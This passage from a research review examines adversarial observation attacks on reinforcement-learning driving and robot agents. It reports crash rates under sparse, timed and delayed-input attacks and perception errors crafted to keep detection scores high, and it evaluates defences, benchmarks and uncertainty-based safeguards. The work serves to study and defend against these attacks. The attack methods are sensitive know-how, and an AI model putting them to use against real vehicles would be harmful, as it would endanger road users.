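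With at most four attacks and ε = 0.05, the guided attacker caused crashes in 64% to 81% of left turns and 56% to 83% of merges from a slip road, depending on the driving agent. Without attacks, the crash rate was at most 2%. Over the six combinations of agent and task, the crash rate averaged 72% with the guided attacker and 64% with an unguided one. Most of that difference came from the TD3 agent in the left turn, where guidance raised the rate from 39% to 81%. In merging, guidance made almost no difference for PPO and SAC, and it lowered the rate for TD3 from 66% to 56%.

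Even the unguided attacker did far worse here than in *Less is More*, with 39% to 72% in the left turn. The driving agents and attack settings differed, so sparse attacks do not always produce a collision rate above 90%.

An attacker that cannot choose the driver's acceleration needs many more alterations. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, studied an attacker that can only replace the current camera image, or the current speed and route data, with the genuine version from ten steps earlier. If the car is approaching an obstacle, the old image makes the obstacle look farther away than it is.

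The attacker learned when to introduce a delay and which input to delay. In the driving simulator CARLA, it could attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. It used 24 attacks on average and raised the PPO agent's collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6%. Delaying a random input at random times gave a collision rate of 4.0%, so timing still helped, but altering about half the steps is not sparse. Results varied greatly between agents, with the learned attack giving collision rates of 18.2% for SAC and 62% for a driving policy based on a vision-language model. Random delays hardly affected the vision-language policy.

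### Training against an attacker that only wants a crash

Many defences train the driver against an attacker in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. The attacker can then earn reward by making the car slow or uncomfortable. In a general-sum game, each side has its own goal, so the attacker can aim only to cause crashes while the driver still balances speed and safety.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this setup for the left turn. The attacker may perturb the driver's observations at every step and learns to plan over several steps. The driver trains against it under two constraints. On true observations, the attacker's value function, which estimates future crashes, must stay low for the driver's chosen action. The driver's actions under true and false observations must also stay similar.

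At ε = 0.03, the standard PPO agent crashed in 96.5% of episodes, DARRL (the strongest earlier defence) in 42.8%, and the new agent in 25.5%. At ε = 0.05, the rates were 99.0%, 31.8% and 12.8%, respectively. The paper reports improvements over DARRL of 30.1% and 27.9%, which are relative gains in success rate, equal to 17 and 19 percentage points.

Both defended agents crashed less often with the larger budget, probably because the attacker's search was imperfect, as in the multi-agent tests described earlier. Under very small perturbations (ε = 0.01), the new agent crashed more often than standard SAC, in 4.0% of episodes compared with 0.6%.

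In one plotted episode, the FNI and DARRL agents had narrow action distributions before the intersection, a sign of strong preferences, and the attack barely changed those distributions. Both agents still crashed while crossing, around steps 15 to 20, so their strong early preferences did not protect them. The plot shows how far the distributions shifted, but it contains no value or uncertainty estimates.

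### A defence built for sparse attacks

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a driving agent specifically against rare, well-timed attacks. The task is again the unprotected left turn in SUMO. Each episode lasts up to 30 steps, and the attacker may act in at most five of them. As in *Less is More*, the attacker learns when to act and which acceleration to induce, and it receives a reward only for a crash.

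The attacker's network has one output for the switch and another for the acceleration. Wei and colleagues update the acceleration output only on attacked steps, because on other steps the chosen acceleration has no effect and learning from what follows would only add noise to the training. To create the false observation, the attacker takes 50 small gradient steps to bring the driver's action as close as possible to the chosen acceleration, while changing each of the observation's 26 numbers by no more than ε. The physical size of the allowed error depends on how the observation is scaled. If 200 metres counts as 1, for example, ε = 0.03 allows an error of 6 metres in a distance.

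The defended driver, called CARRL, learns with SAC, which stores past experience in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. At most a sixth of the steps in a full episode are attacked, so ordinary sampling would rarely include them. Wei and colleagues keep attacked and unattacked steps in two separate buffers and draw half of each training batch from each.

They also add a consistency constraint,

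E[ D_KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s̃) ) ] ≤ 0.1,

where s is the true observation, s̃ the false one, and the average covers attacked steps only. On other steps the two observations are identical and the divergence is zero, so including them would make the constraint easy to satisfy without any gain in robustness. A penalty enforces the constraint and grows while the driver violates it. Training alternates between the attacker and the driver, so the driver does not face one fixed pattern of attack.

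The table gives each agent's collision rate, with its mean speed in metres per second in brackets. SAC-Lag is SAC with a safety constraint.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0% (12.97) | 82.17% (13.40) | 87.33% (13.44) | 90.00% (13.39) |
| SAC | 10.83% (12.81) | 56.67% (13.03) | 87.00% (13.17) | 90.83% (13.32) |
| TD3 | 12.67% (12.76) | 57.67% (12.98) | 82.50% (13.04) | 89.50% (12.79) |
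| SAC-Lag | 3.67% (12.68) | 31.83% (12.33) | 50.50% (11.72) | 61.33% (11.42) |
| FNI | 0% (12.62) | 56.33% (13.13) | 76.67% (13.29) | 87.33% (13.29) |
| DARRL | 18.33% (12.73) | 51.83% (12.40) | 57.83% (12.14) | 65.17% (12.00) |
| CARRL | 0% (10.98) | 3.67% (10.85) | 4.40% (10.91) | 38.67% (11.28) |

Several percentages in the paper's text are differences in percentage points. The abstract's "at least 22.66%" reduction in collisions is the gap between 61.33% and 38.67% at ε = 0.07, which is a relative reduction of 37%. The introduction pairs CARRL's rate of 3.67% with a reduction of 46.1%, but that reduction is the gap between SAC-Lag and CARRL at ε = 0.05, where CARRL's rate is 4.40%. The gap at ε = 0.03 is 28.16 points.

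CARRL protects well up to ε = 0.05 but much less at 0.07, where it crashes in more than a third of episodes. Without an attack, it drives at 10.98 metres per second, 15% slower than PPO, although both complete every turn. Some of its robustness may come from driving slowly, which leaves more room to correct an error. A standard agent with a lower speed limit would have been a useful comparison.

Wei and colleagues also removed the limit on the number of attacks and compared CARRL with a version trained under attack at every step. They report that CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions and a 6.5% lower success rate. If these are also differences in percentage points, the share of episodes in which the car neither crashed nor completed the turn must have been about 33 points higher for CARRL. Stopping in a junction is safer than crashing, but it is still poor driving.

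DARRL crashes in 18.33% of unattacked episodes here, compared with 1.5% in the 2025 general-sum study of the same manoeuvre, so this version may be weaker than it should be. The averages also do not fit the stated design of five training runs with 500 test episodes each, because 2,500 episodes can give a rate of 82.16% or 82.20% but not 82.17%. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between 82% and 4%, but small differences between the agents mean little.

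### Does a faster car show overconfidence?

At ε = 0.03, the PPO agent's collision rate rises from 0 to 82% and its mean speed rises from 12.97 to 13.40 metres per second. The increase in speed could suggest that the agent is driving confidently into danger, but it is only 3% and there are other explanations for it.

A crash ends the episode, so the average speeds with and without an attack cover different parts of the drive. The PPO results in *Less is More* give an estimate of the difference. Reward per step is speed divided by 15, minus 1 for a crash, so the average reward and average speed together imply an episode length of about 29.5 steps without an attack and 18.5 with one. If Wei and colleagues' episodes shorten in the same way, the attacked average leaves out roughly the last 12 steps. Suppose a normal drive averages 13.4 metres per second over the first 18 steps and 12.3 over the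 last 12, perhaps because the car slows in the turn. Its overall average is then 12.96, almost the same as the unattacked 12.97. Ending the drive at step 18 would raise the average to 13.4 even if the car drove no differently. If the car normally speeds up towards the end, ending early would instead hide part of any real increase in speed caused by the attack.

The attacker also chose the acceleration. It used a gradient search to find any false observation that produces the chosen action, whether or not that observation makes the road look safer. *Less is More* shows that speed can rise even when the agent's perception is correct. In one test, the attacker left the observations alone and overwrote the agent's action directly. The PPO agent crashed in every episode, and its mean speed rose from 13.09 to 13.66 metres per second, slightly more than under false observations. Mean speed rose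 for the other three agents too. Fan and colleagues explain the increase by saying that higher speeds often precede collisions. This explanation requires no change in the agent's confidence.

Not all the agents speed up. At ε = 0.03, SAC-Lag slows from 12.68 to 12.33 metres per second while its collision rate rises from 3.67% to 31.83%, and at ε = 0.07 it is slower still and crashes twice as often. DARRL shows the same pattern. The attacker may have made these cars brake in the path of other vehicles, or they may have braked too late once the observations were true again. Mean speed is not enough to tell which happened, and Wei and colleagues do not report which accelerations the attacker induced.

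By this report's working definition, the PPO results show dangerous action but not overconfidence, because they include no confidence signals. To test for overconfidence, an experimenter could record the agent's value estimates for the true and false observations at each attacked step, then compare the estimates for the false observations with those from turns that really are safe. Comparing speeds with and without the attack, at the same step and in the same traffic, would remove the effect of shortened episodes.

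## How robustness near danger is measured

A collision rate means little without details of the attack. Standard PPO agents crashed in 82% of left turns in the test by Wei and colleagues and in 96.5% in the general-sum study by Fan and colleagues. Both groups used the SUMO simulator and ε = 0.03, but Wei's attacker could alter at most five observations per drive, while Fan's could alter all of them.

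### What an evaluation has to fix

Zhu and colleagues describe the attacker in their multi-agent tests by knowledge, capability and objective. Differences in knowledge alone can change a result greatly. In the physical part of their demonstration-guided study, Fan and colleagues attacked a small camera-guided robot on an indoor track. Each drive's score was the share of its 300 steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. Under a version of the maximum-action-difference attack, the score was 83.9% when the attacker had the robot's own policy, but 34.7% when the attacker had the same budget and had to compute the perturbations on a substitute policy.

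An attack that lowers reward can make a car safer, as in Car-Run, so the attacker's objective matters. Zhu and colleagues' attacker seeks the highest safety cost it can cause without lowering the reward by more than a stated tolerance.

The perturbation budget should be in physical units, such as metres and metres per second, so that it can be compared across tasks. In their simulations, Fan and colleagues applied ε to the raw observations, with values of 0.003 to 0.007 in the driving simulator MetaDrive and up to 0.20 for other simulated vehicles, which can't be compared in this way. For delayed data, the natural unit is time. Xiong and Chang point out that driving systems match messages from different sensors by their time stamps, without checking that the contents belong to the same moment, so an attacker who forges time stamps can pass off old data as current. For attacks on selected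 steps, the evaluation should also report the maximum number of attacks allowed and the average number used.

The simulator affects collision rates even without an attacker. *REINS* (2026), a study of trajectory planning, compares two ways of simulating motorway traffic. A planner called Plan-R1 crashed in 12.8% of runs when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in 15.4% when nearby vehicles could react to its car.

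Results also vary between runs. In the general-sum driving study, PPO at ε = 0.01 crashed in 58.7% of episodes on average, with a spread of 31.5 percentage points, so a single run could have made it look much safer or much worse than its average. An evaluation needs several training runs as well as repeated test drives, because drives that all use the same trained network can't show this variation, even with new random seeds.

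Finally, comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much of the harm comes from the attacker's choices. Noise did not drive the robot off the indoor track in any of five attempts, while the demonstration-guided attack did so in 17 of 19. But in the simulated Car-Run task, noise did more harm than that attack at the smallest budget.

### Comparing the outcome measures

Return, the total reward of an episode, is the most common measure of robustness but the least informative about danger. In the invented example below, each agent makes 100 drives under the same attack. A completed drive earns 80 points if it is slow and 100 if it is fast, and a crash earns 0.

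| Measure (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean return | 80 | 80 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of returns | 80 | 0 |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
| Collision rate | 0% | 20% |
| Mean speed | 10 m/s | 13 m/s |
| Median of the smallest time to collision | 3.0 s | 0.9 s |

Agent A always drives slowly and finishes. Agent B drives fast and crashes once in five drives, but its faster finishes earn enough extra reward to offset the crashes. Anyone who compared only the mean returns would call the two equally robust.

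In MetaDrive, too, the strongest attack by Fan and colleagues reduced average return only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, but raised average cost from 0.01 to 11.93. Cost here counts only steps above a speed limit of 10 kilometres per hour. Collisions and road departures end the episode but add no cost, so the increase does not show that the agent crashed more often.

In Drone-Circle, the total cost was misleading because episodes ended early. As the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, yet the total cost fell at the larger budgets. The score for the indoor robot avoids this problem because it counts every step after an exit as a violation.

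Collision rate and success rate don't always add up to 100%. In the general-sum study, an attack with ε = 0.03 left the TD3 agent with a collision rate of 45% and a success rate of 3%. The car neither crashed nor completed its turn in about half the episodes, and its mean speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 metres per second. TD3 would look far more robust than PPO if collision rate were the only measure.

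In some tests, collisions are also too rare to distinguish a narrow escape from a safe drive. The smallest time to collision in each run can distinguish them, provided the experimenter computes it from true positions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) uses this measure for conventional safety controllers. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the smallest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. On average, braking began 0.6 seconds after the true distance crossed the braking threshold. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

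### RoAd-RL

Most studies use their own code, attacks and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. To address this, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön released a common software library and a benchmark in *RoAd-RL* (June 2026). The benchmark's two tasks are landing a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a multi-lane road (Highway). For each task, they trained agents with PPO, SAC and DQN, which learns Q-values for a fixed list of actions.

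The attacks on each agent were the fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version of it, and a method that changes only the most influential inputs. The defences all process the observation before it reaches the policy. For example, smoothing averages the last three observations, feature squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels, and a detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted. Including the cases without an attack or a defence, there were 192 combinations, each tested with five budgets from 0 to 0.05, three random seeds, and 40 episodes per seed and budget.

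The score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the same area without attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and agent | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander, DQN | One step | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC | Ten steps | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
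| Highway, DQN | One step | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway, PPO | Ten steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highway, SAC | Ten steps | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Some defences did more damage than the attacks. The detector cut the SAC driver's score by over 80% in a task where the attack alone did no harm. A false alarm makes the agent act on an old observation, which may explain the loss. Smoothing cut the same driver's score by almost half, although the abstract describes it as consistently strong.

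Several high scores are weak evidence of robustness. On Highway, PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and every defence, but an agent that ignored its observations would get the same score. Attacks on SAC faced a tighter limit than attacks on DQN, because for continuous actions the ε limit applied to the overall length of the perturbation instead of to each input. Changing all 25 Highway inputs by 0.05 gives a length of 0.25, five times the limit for attacks on SAC.

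Averaging over budgets can also hide a collapse in return. An agent that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 still scores 0.75. The library can compute worst-case returns and safety violations, but the published results cover only return, so the Highway scores don't show how often the cars crashed.

### ARB4WM

*ARB4WM*, also from June 2026, covers agents with a learned world model. Such an agent compresses each camera image into an internal state, predicts how that state will change, and learns its policy from imagined sequences of states. The internal state keeps information from earlier images, so one false image can affect decisions after the attack has stopped.

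The benchmark compares four agents of this type, all variants of a design called Dreamer, on 20 simulated tasks. Ten are robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, scored by success rate. The other ten, from the DeepMind Control Suite, include walking and balancing a pole, and their score is a return of up to 1,000. Each result averages 20 test runs. The attacker has full access to the agent and aims perturbations at one of five targets:

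- Policy divergence moves the action probabilities away from their normal values.
- Policy entropy makes the action probabilities as spread out as possible.
- Value suppression lowers the agent's value estimate.
- Latent drift moves the internal state away from its normal value.
- Dynamics consistency widens the gap between the internal state the agent predicted and the one it infers from the image.

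The next table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four. As in *RoAd-RL*, the score is an area under the curve, but here 1 stands for the highest possible result on the task. The last column covers all 80 pairs of agent and task.

| Target | Robot-arm tasks | Control Suite | Most harmful attack in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 | not counted |
| Policy divergence | 0.59 | 0.35 | 12 of 80 |
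| Policy entropy | 0.47 | 0.38 | 28 of 80 |
| Value suppression | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32 of 80 |
| Latent drift | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 of 80 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4 of 80 |

R2-Dreamer's score also depended on when the attacker altered its images. Its average on four Control Suite tasks was 0.58 when the attacker altered every image, 0.75 when it altered only the first half of the episode, and 0.81 when it altered only the second half. Early errors did more harm, which fits the idea that they persist in the agent's memory. When the attacker altered every fourth image, the score was 0.94. This is compatible with the driving studies in which a few perturbations caused most cars to crash, because the attacker in those studies chose when to perturb the images instead of doing so at fixed intervals.

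Simple defences such as image compression and median filtering restored part of the lost performance. Their benefit shrank when the attacker accounted for them in computing the perturbation. They also helped much less with balancing a pole than with sliding a plate, probably because smoothing blurs the thin pole.

The entropy attack affects confidence most directly, but it makes the agent hesitant, which in continuous control can mean unsteady forces or a missed contact. Value suppression also lowers a confidence signal. One of these two attacks was the most harmful in 60 of the 80 pairs, so an agent can fail badly under an attack designed to make it less confident.

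The benchmark contains no attack that lowers entropy or raises the value estimate, so it can't show whether false confidence would be more harmful than hesitation. It also reports returns and success rates without measuring safety separately, so a low score could mean that a robot arm stopped short of its target or that it hit something.

### Unequal budgets for unequal inputs

Both benchmarks apply one ε to every part of the observation. This is at least consistent for pixels, which all share a scale, but a robot's state includes quantities as different as height and turning speed, for which the same number doesn't mean the same error.

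Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show that the same error can do far more harm in one input than in another. They added a constant error to one input at a time in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A standard agent earned a reward of 3,548 without any error and 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's turning speed. The robot can also tolerate less error when it is about to fall than when it is stable. A test that uses a single error limit, ε, may therefore be too mild for some inputs and too harsh for others.

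Their method, published in November 2026, gives each input i its own budget rᵢ(s), which changes with the state. The user chooses a tolerance β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return, and the method looks for the largest budgets that keep the worst loss within β. Solving this exactly is impractical. After several approximations, the budget becomes

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ is how steeply the expected return changes with a small error in input i, and Mᵢ measures how fast the harm accelerates as the error grows. Mᵢ also includes a penalty for changing the agent's behaviour, because an agent that acts differently soon reaches states where the approximation no longer holds. The constant κ comes from unattacked runs and rises with β. For example, with κ = 1 and Mᵢ = 4, an input with gᵢ = 0.2 gets a budget of 0.2, and one with gᵢ = 0.8 gets 0.05.

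Chen and colleagues tested the budgets on three simulated robots, four training methods and four attacks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, ε = 0.1 reduced a standard agent's discounted return by up to 253.5 points but reduced that of one robustly trained agent by only 1.4, so ε was a poor guide to the damage. With β = 20, the largest loss for each of the four agents was between 4.2 and 19.9 points.

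Across the 48 combinations of robot, training method and β, the largest measured loss stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25β in 85%. Some misses were large, such as a Hopper agent that lost 127.7 with β = 40. The behaviour penalty also needs separate tuning for each robot and training method, and without it the losses were often many times β.

The method has a more basic limitation for measuring danger, because it shrinks the budget wherever the agent is fragile, and a real attacker has no reason to be gentler there. The resulting sets describe how much error the agent can tolerate. A safety evaluation must also measure how much error an attacker can cause, which depends on the sensor's physics, and should flag every state where that exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance would also have to be defined in terms of safety cost, since a small loss of return can coincide with a large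 rise in violations. Discounting makes this worse by giving little weight to a fall late in the episode.

### Good perception scores and crashes

Developers often test a self-driving car's perception separately from its planner, which chooses the path and speed. They compare the vehicles the perception system reports with those actually present, and a high score suggests the planner will receive good information. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that would leave this score high and still cause a crash.

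They used the driving simulator CARLA, two planners and five situations, including overtaking and turning at a junction. They first hid one vehicle from the planner for a whole drive. If the car crashed, they shortened the hidden period as far as they could with the car still crashing. They then restored more of the missing detections, with small errors in position and direction, and kept each change that raised the perception score and still led to the crash.

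In one left turn, the car crashed even though the final sequence of detections omitted the other vehicle in only one frame and included it in 389. The sequence's average position error was 6 centimetres, and its nuScenes detection score, a standard measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.98. Most of the sequences scored above the 99th percentile of what a leading detector achieved on real driving data. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any situation.

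A perception score averages over many vehicles and moments, so it can stay high even when a split-second error about one vehicle causes a crash. The search placed its errors where the car passed close to another vehicle and left perception of the rest of the scene almost perfect. Testing perception alone therefore can't establish that a car is safe. The test has to feed the errors to the planner, let the car move, and measure what happens.

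These failures may be rare without an attacker. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to the harmful sequences, the crashes soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high. The harmful sequences are thus isolated among many harmless ones, although nobody can yet calculate how likely a car is to encounter one. An attacker would need precise control to produce such a sequence, and imprecision in a physical attack might make it harmless.

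One planner solved an optimisation problem and the other followed fixed rules for keeping its distance, so neither was a reinforcement learning agent. The averaging problem is the same for a learned policy, but such a policy might crash more or less often than these planners did.

### Measuring overconfidence directly

To test the working definition of overconfidence, an experimenter would log the true margin, the perceived margin, a confidence signal and the action at every step. In the earlier braking example, a false distance reading made a true margin of 1.2 metres appear to be 5.2 metres. Suppose the car keeps its speed, with a lead of 0.58 over braking. If the lead is also about 0.58 on unattacked drives when the margin really is 5.2 metres, the car is overconfident in its action preference. If the lead on those drives is usually 0.90, the car is acting dangerously, but with reduced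 confidence.

The agent should also process the true observation at each attacked step, as in the test suggested for the left turn. A separate unattacked drive is a poor comparison because it diverges as soon as one action differs. If the agent has memory, the comparison requires a copy of the agent that has received only true observations from the same drive.

The perceived margin is easy to compute when the observation contains distances. When the observation is an image, the experimenter would need a second network to estimate distance, and the perturbation might change the policy's action without changing that network's estimate.

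A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that reports all four quantities together for a reinforcement learning agent under an observation attack, although one may exist under another name. The closest studies each supply some of the parts:

- Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, corrupted the distances that a simulated humanoid robot perceived and logged the true distance to the nearest obstacle at every step. They tested safety filters, which correct another controller's actions, and recorded no confidence signal.
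- *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) plots a learned safety estimate against the safety value of the state that followed. The two differed significantly, but the cause was a change in the environment, not false observations.
- The general-sum driving study plots action distributions step by step with and without an attack, but no safety margins.

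An experimenter could add most of the missing data to existing driving tests without training a new agent. The simulator already holds the true positions, the attack code holds the false observation, and the policy and value networks compute the confidence signals whenever they process an observation.

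## Uncertainty estimates as a defence, and attacks on them

An agent that estimates its uncertainty at every step can slow down or hand over control when the estimate is high. Researchers have built robots that do this since at least 2017, and the approach has reduced crashes in unfamiliar surroundings and with faulty sensors. Attacks are harder to defend against, because a well-chosen false observation might both hide the hazard and keep the uncertainty estimate low.

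### From an estimate to a cautious action

The simplest design uses a threshold. At each step, the agent estimates its epistemic uncertainty, for example from the disagreement among the models in an ensemble, and compares it with a limit the designer set using normal runs. If the uncertainty is above the limit, the agent brakes, switches to a more cautious policy or calls a human. Otherwise, it takes its usual action.

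A threshold changes the agent's behaviour abruptly. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, instead added uncertainty to predicted risk, so that caution increases gradually. Their robots choose from a list of short movements, each with its own direction and speed. For every movement, several networks predict from the camera image whether the robot will collide. Each network outputs a number f, which the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts into a probability. The robot then computes a cautious collision probability,

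P̃ = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where the designer chooses λ. It multiplies P̃ by the square of its speed, adds the cost of missing its target speed, and starts the movement with the lowest total.

Suppose f averages −2, which corresponds to a collision probability of 0.12. With λ = 1, P̃ is 0.18 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.73 if it is 3. Halving the speed divides the collision cost by four, so a robot whose networks disagree has a strong reason to slow down. Kahn and colleagues measure the disagreement on f because widely different values of f can all give probabilities near zero.

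The case for using such a design against observation attacks near a hazard rests on four premises:

1. A false observation that leads the agent into danger also raises its uncertainty estimate.
2. The estimate rises early enough for a different action to help.
3. The cautious action is safe in the true state.
4. An attacker cannot cause the dangerous action while keeping the estimate low.

Experiments with unfamiliar or noisy input can test the first three, but testing the fourth requires an attacker who knows about the estimate and tries to lower it.

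### Unfamiliar surroundings and faulty sensors

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them, and Kahn and colleagues wanted those early crashes to be slow. In one experiment, a radio-controlled car learned to drive at 1.2 metres per second without hitting anything. With the uncertainty term, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second during training and reached a similar speed, but this small difference comes from only two training runs per setting. Over five runs per setting, a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had substantially fewer crashes with the uncertainty term but took longer to approach its target speed.

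Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty term helped simply by slowing the robot everywhere. On a simulated quadrotor, they replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 improved it but greatly reduced performance. The estimate therefore carried some information about where caution was needed.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method to moving obstacles. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. Five networks, each with 20 dropout passes, gave 100 collision predictions per step, which took 32 milliseconds. The vehicle chose among 11 movements in different directions and took the one with the lowest value of

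200 × variance of the predictions + 25 × mean prediction + 2 × time to goal.

Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of the variance term because stopping or slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Their vehicle steers away from the uncertain region instead.

They then degraded the observations in ways that had not occurred in training. The table gives the average uncertainty, summed over the 11 movements, and compares the system's collisions with and without the variance term.

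| Observation | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with no variance term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.36 | similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | fewer |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 | fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | similar |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | fewer |

Uncertainty rose in every degraded condition, which supports the first premise for random faults. But higher uncertainty did not always prevent collisions. When observations were missing, the estimate rose more than fivefold, yet the collision rate did not fall.

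In another test, Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle among pedestrians who make way for others, then tested it among pedestrians who do not. The uncertainty estimate did not increase significantly. They suggest that dropout was overconfident, or that the observations may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away. An attacker who displays an ordinary scene would benefit from the same weakness.

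Neither study involved an attacker, but Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot may fail catastrophically if its uncertainty estimates are too optimistic, and an attacker would try to make them so.

### When the agent knows what it cannot see

This defence can fail because the uncertainty estimates are poor or because the agent uses good estimates badly. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, ruled out the first problem by telling the agent exactly which vehicles were missing from its observation.

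In CARLA, a car had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible behind two vehicles that braked periodically. It observed the road as a coarse overhead map. The experimenters erased some of the vehicles from this map, such as the one directly ahead, and changed which ones were missing at random intervals. They trained three agents with PPO. One always had a correct map. The other two had maps with erased vehicles, and one of them also received an input identifying the vehicles currently missing.

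The next table shows the results for 60 test drives per condition. "Mixed" means the missing vehicles changed during the drive. The completion rates combine data from several of the study's tables.

| Measure | Trained on a correct map | Erased vehicles, not told | Erased vehicles, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives completed, correct map | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Drives completed, mixed | 0% | 58% | 33% |
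| Share of steps spent braking, mixed | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the vehicle ahead, mixed | 22.7 m | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |
| Average length of a drive, mixed | 552 steps | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |

The agent trained on a correct map always hit the vehicle ahead when the map omitted it. The uninformed agent learned to drive defensively everywhere, braking more and keeping a larger gap. The informed agent kept its distance when told that the map omitted a vehicle ahead, and followed more closely when told that the map of the road ahead was correct. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks.

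However, the informed agent finished fewer drives than the uninformed one in all five test conditions, with a gap of 25 percentage points in the mixed condition. Its drives averaged 2,516 steps, while a drive that ran out of time lasted 7,500, so most of its failures were probably collisions. It also earned 16% less reward in the mixed condition. It could have matched the uninformed agent by ignoring the extra input, so training evidently did not find the best use of the information. Only one agent was trained per condition, and another training run might have gone better. But the result shows that even a perfect uncertainty signal is not enough by itself to make an agent safer, and that an agent that relies on such a signal may give up a safety margin it still needs.

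The missing vehicles were random here as well. An attacker would not send the agent a list of what it had erased.

### Risk and uncertainty as separate triggers

A designer can put a fixed rule between the policy and the motors instead of relying on the agent to learn caution. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this for robot arms that learn by practising. Before each action, a separate network estimates the risk of a future safety violation and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm to a safer position.

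The network gets both numbers from one pass, without an ensemble. It outputs four values, m, ν, α and β, which describe a probability distribution over possible predictions. The risk is L(m), with the same logistic function as before, and the epistemic uncertainty is

u² = β / (ν(α − 1)).

Here ν represents the amount of evidence behind the prediction. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, u² is 0.1 when ν = 10 and 1 when ν = 1. Training penalises the network for reporting strong evidence when its prediction is far off. The main experiment, plugging in a USB connector, used thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the weaker evidence (ν = 1) would trigger recovery even if the predicted risk were low.

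On the real robot, each method trained for three sessions of three hours. Unsafe events, such as excessive force or entering a forbidden zone, averaged 15 per session with both triggers and 32 with the risk trigger alone. The final success rate was 83% with both triggers and 66% with the risk trigger alone. Across this task and two simulated ones, using both triggers reduced unsafe events by 23.5% compared with risk alone and 31.1% compared with uncertainty alone. Uncertainty was therefore the weaker trigger, but it caught cases that the risk estimate missed.

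Shithil and Liu also tested how well the network predicted which attempts would become unsafe. In familiar conditions, it caught 82% of unsafe attempts at the USB task. When they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it caught 57%, while an ensemble caught 43% and took about three times as long to compute. In a simulated task that required placing a nut on a peg, the network caught only 48% of unsafe attempts under altered conditions.

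The system missed more than four in ten unsafe attempts at the USB task, although the changes to the scene were visible and nobody had designed them to mislead the robot. This counts against the first premise even without an attacker. The fixed rule did prevent many accidents, and Shithil and Liu claim no guarantee beyond that.

### Detecting the attack

Other defences try to detect attacks without measuring the agent's uncertainty about its action. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built one that uses the driving network's internal activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute to produce an action. They trained standard anomaly detectors to recognise the usual patterns in activations recorded during normal driving, with no attacks in the training data.

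The researchers then used observation attacks in a multi-lane traffic simulator to force one of three behaviours: constant acceleration, constant braking or repeated lane changes. The acceleration attack is the most relevant here because it makes the car speed up towards other vehicles. With the largest perturbations, eight of the eleven detectors had a rounded AUC of 1.00, meaning they separated attacked from normal observations almost perfectly. The weakest scored 0.90.

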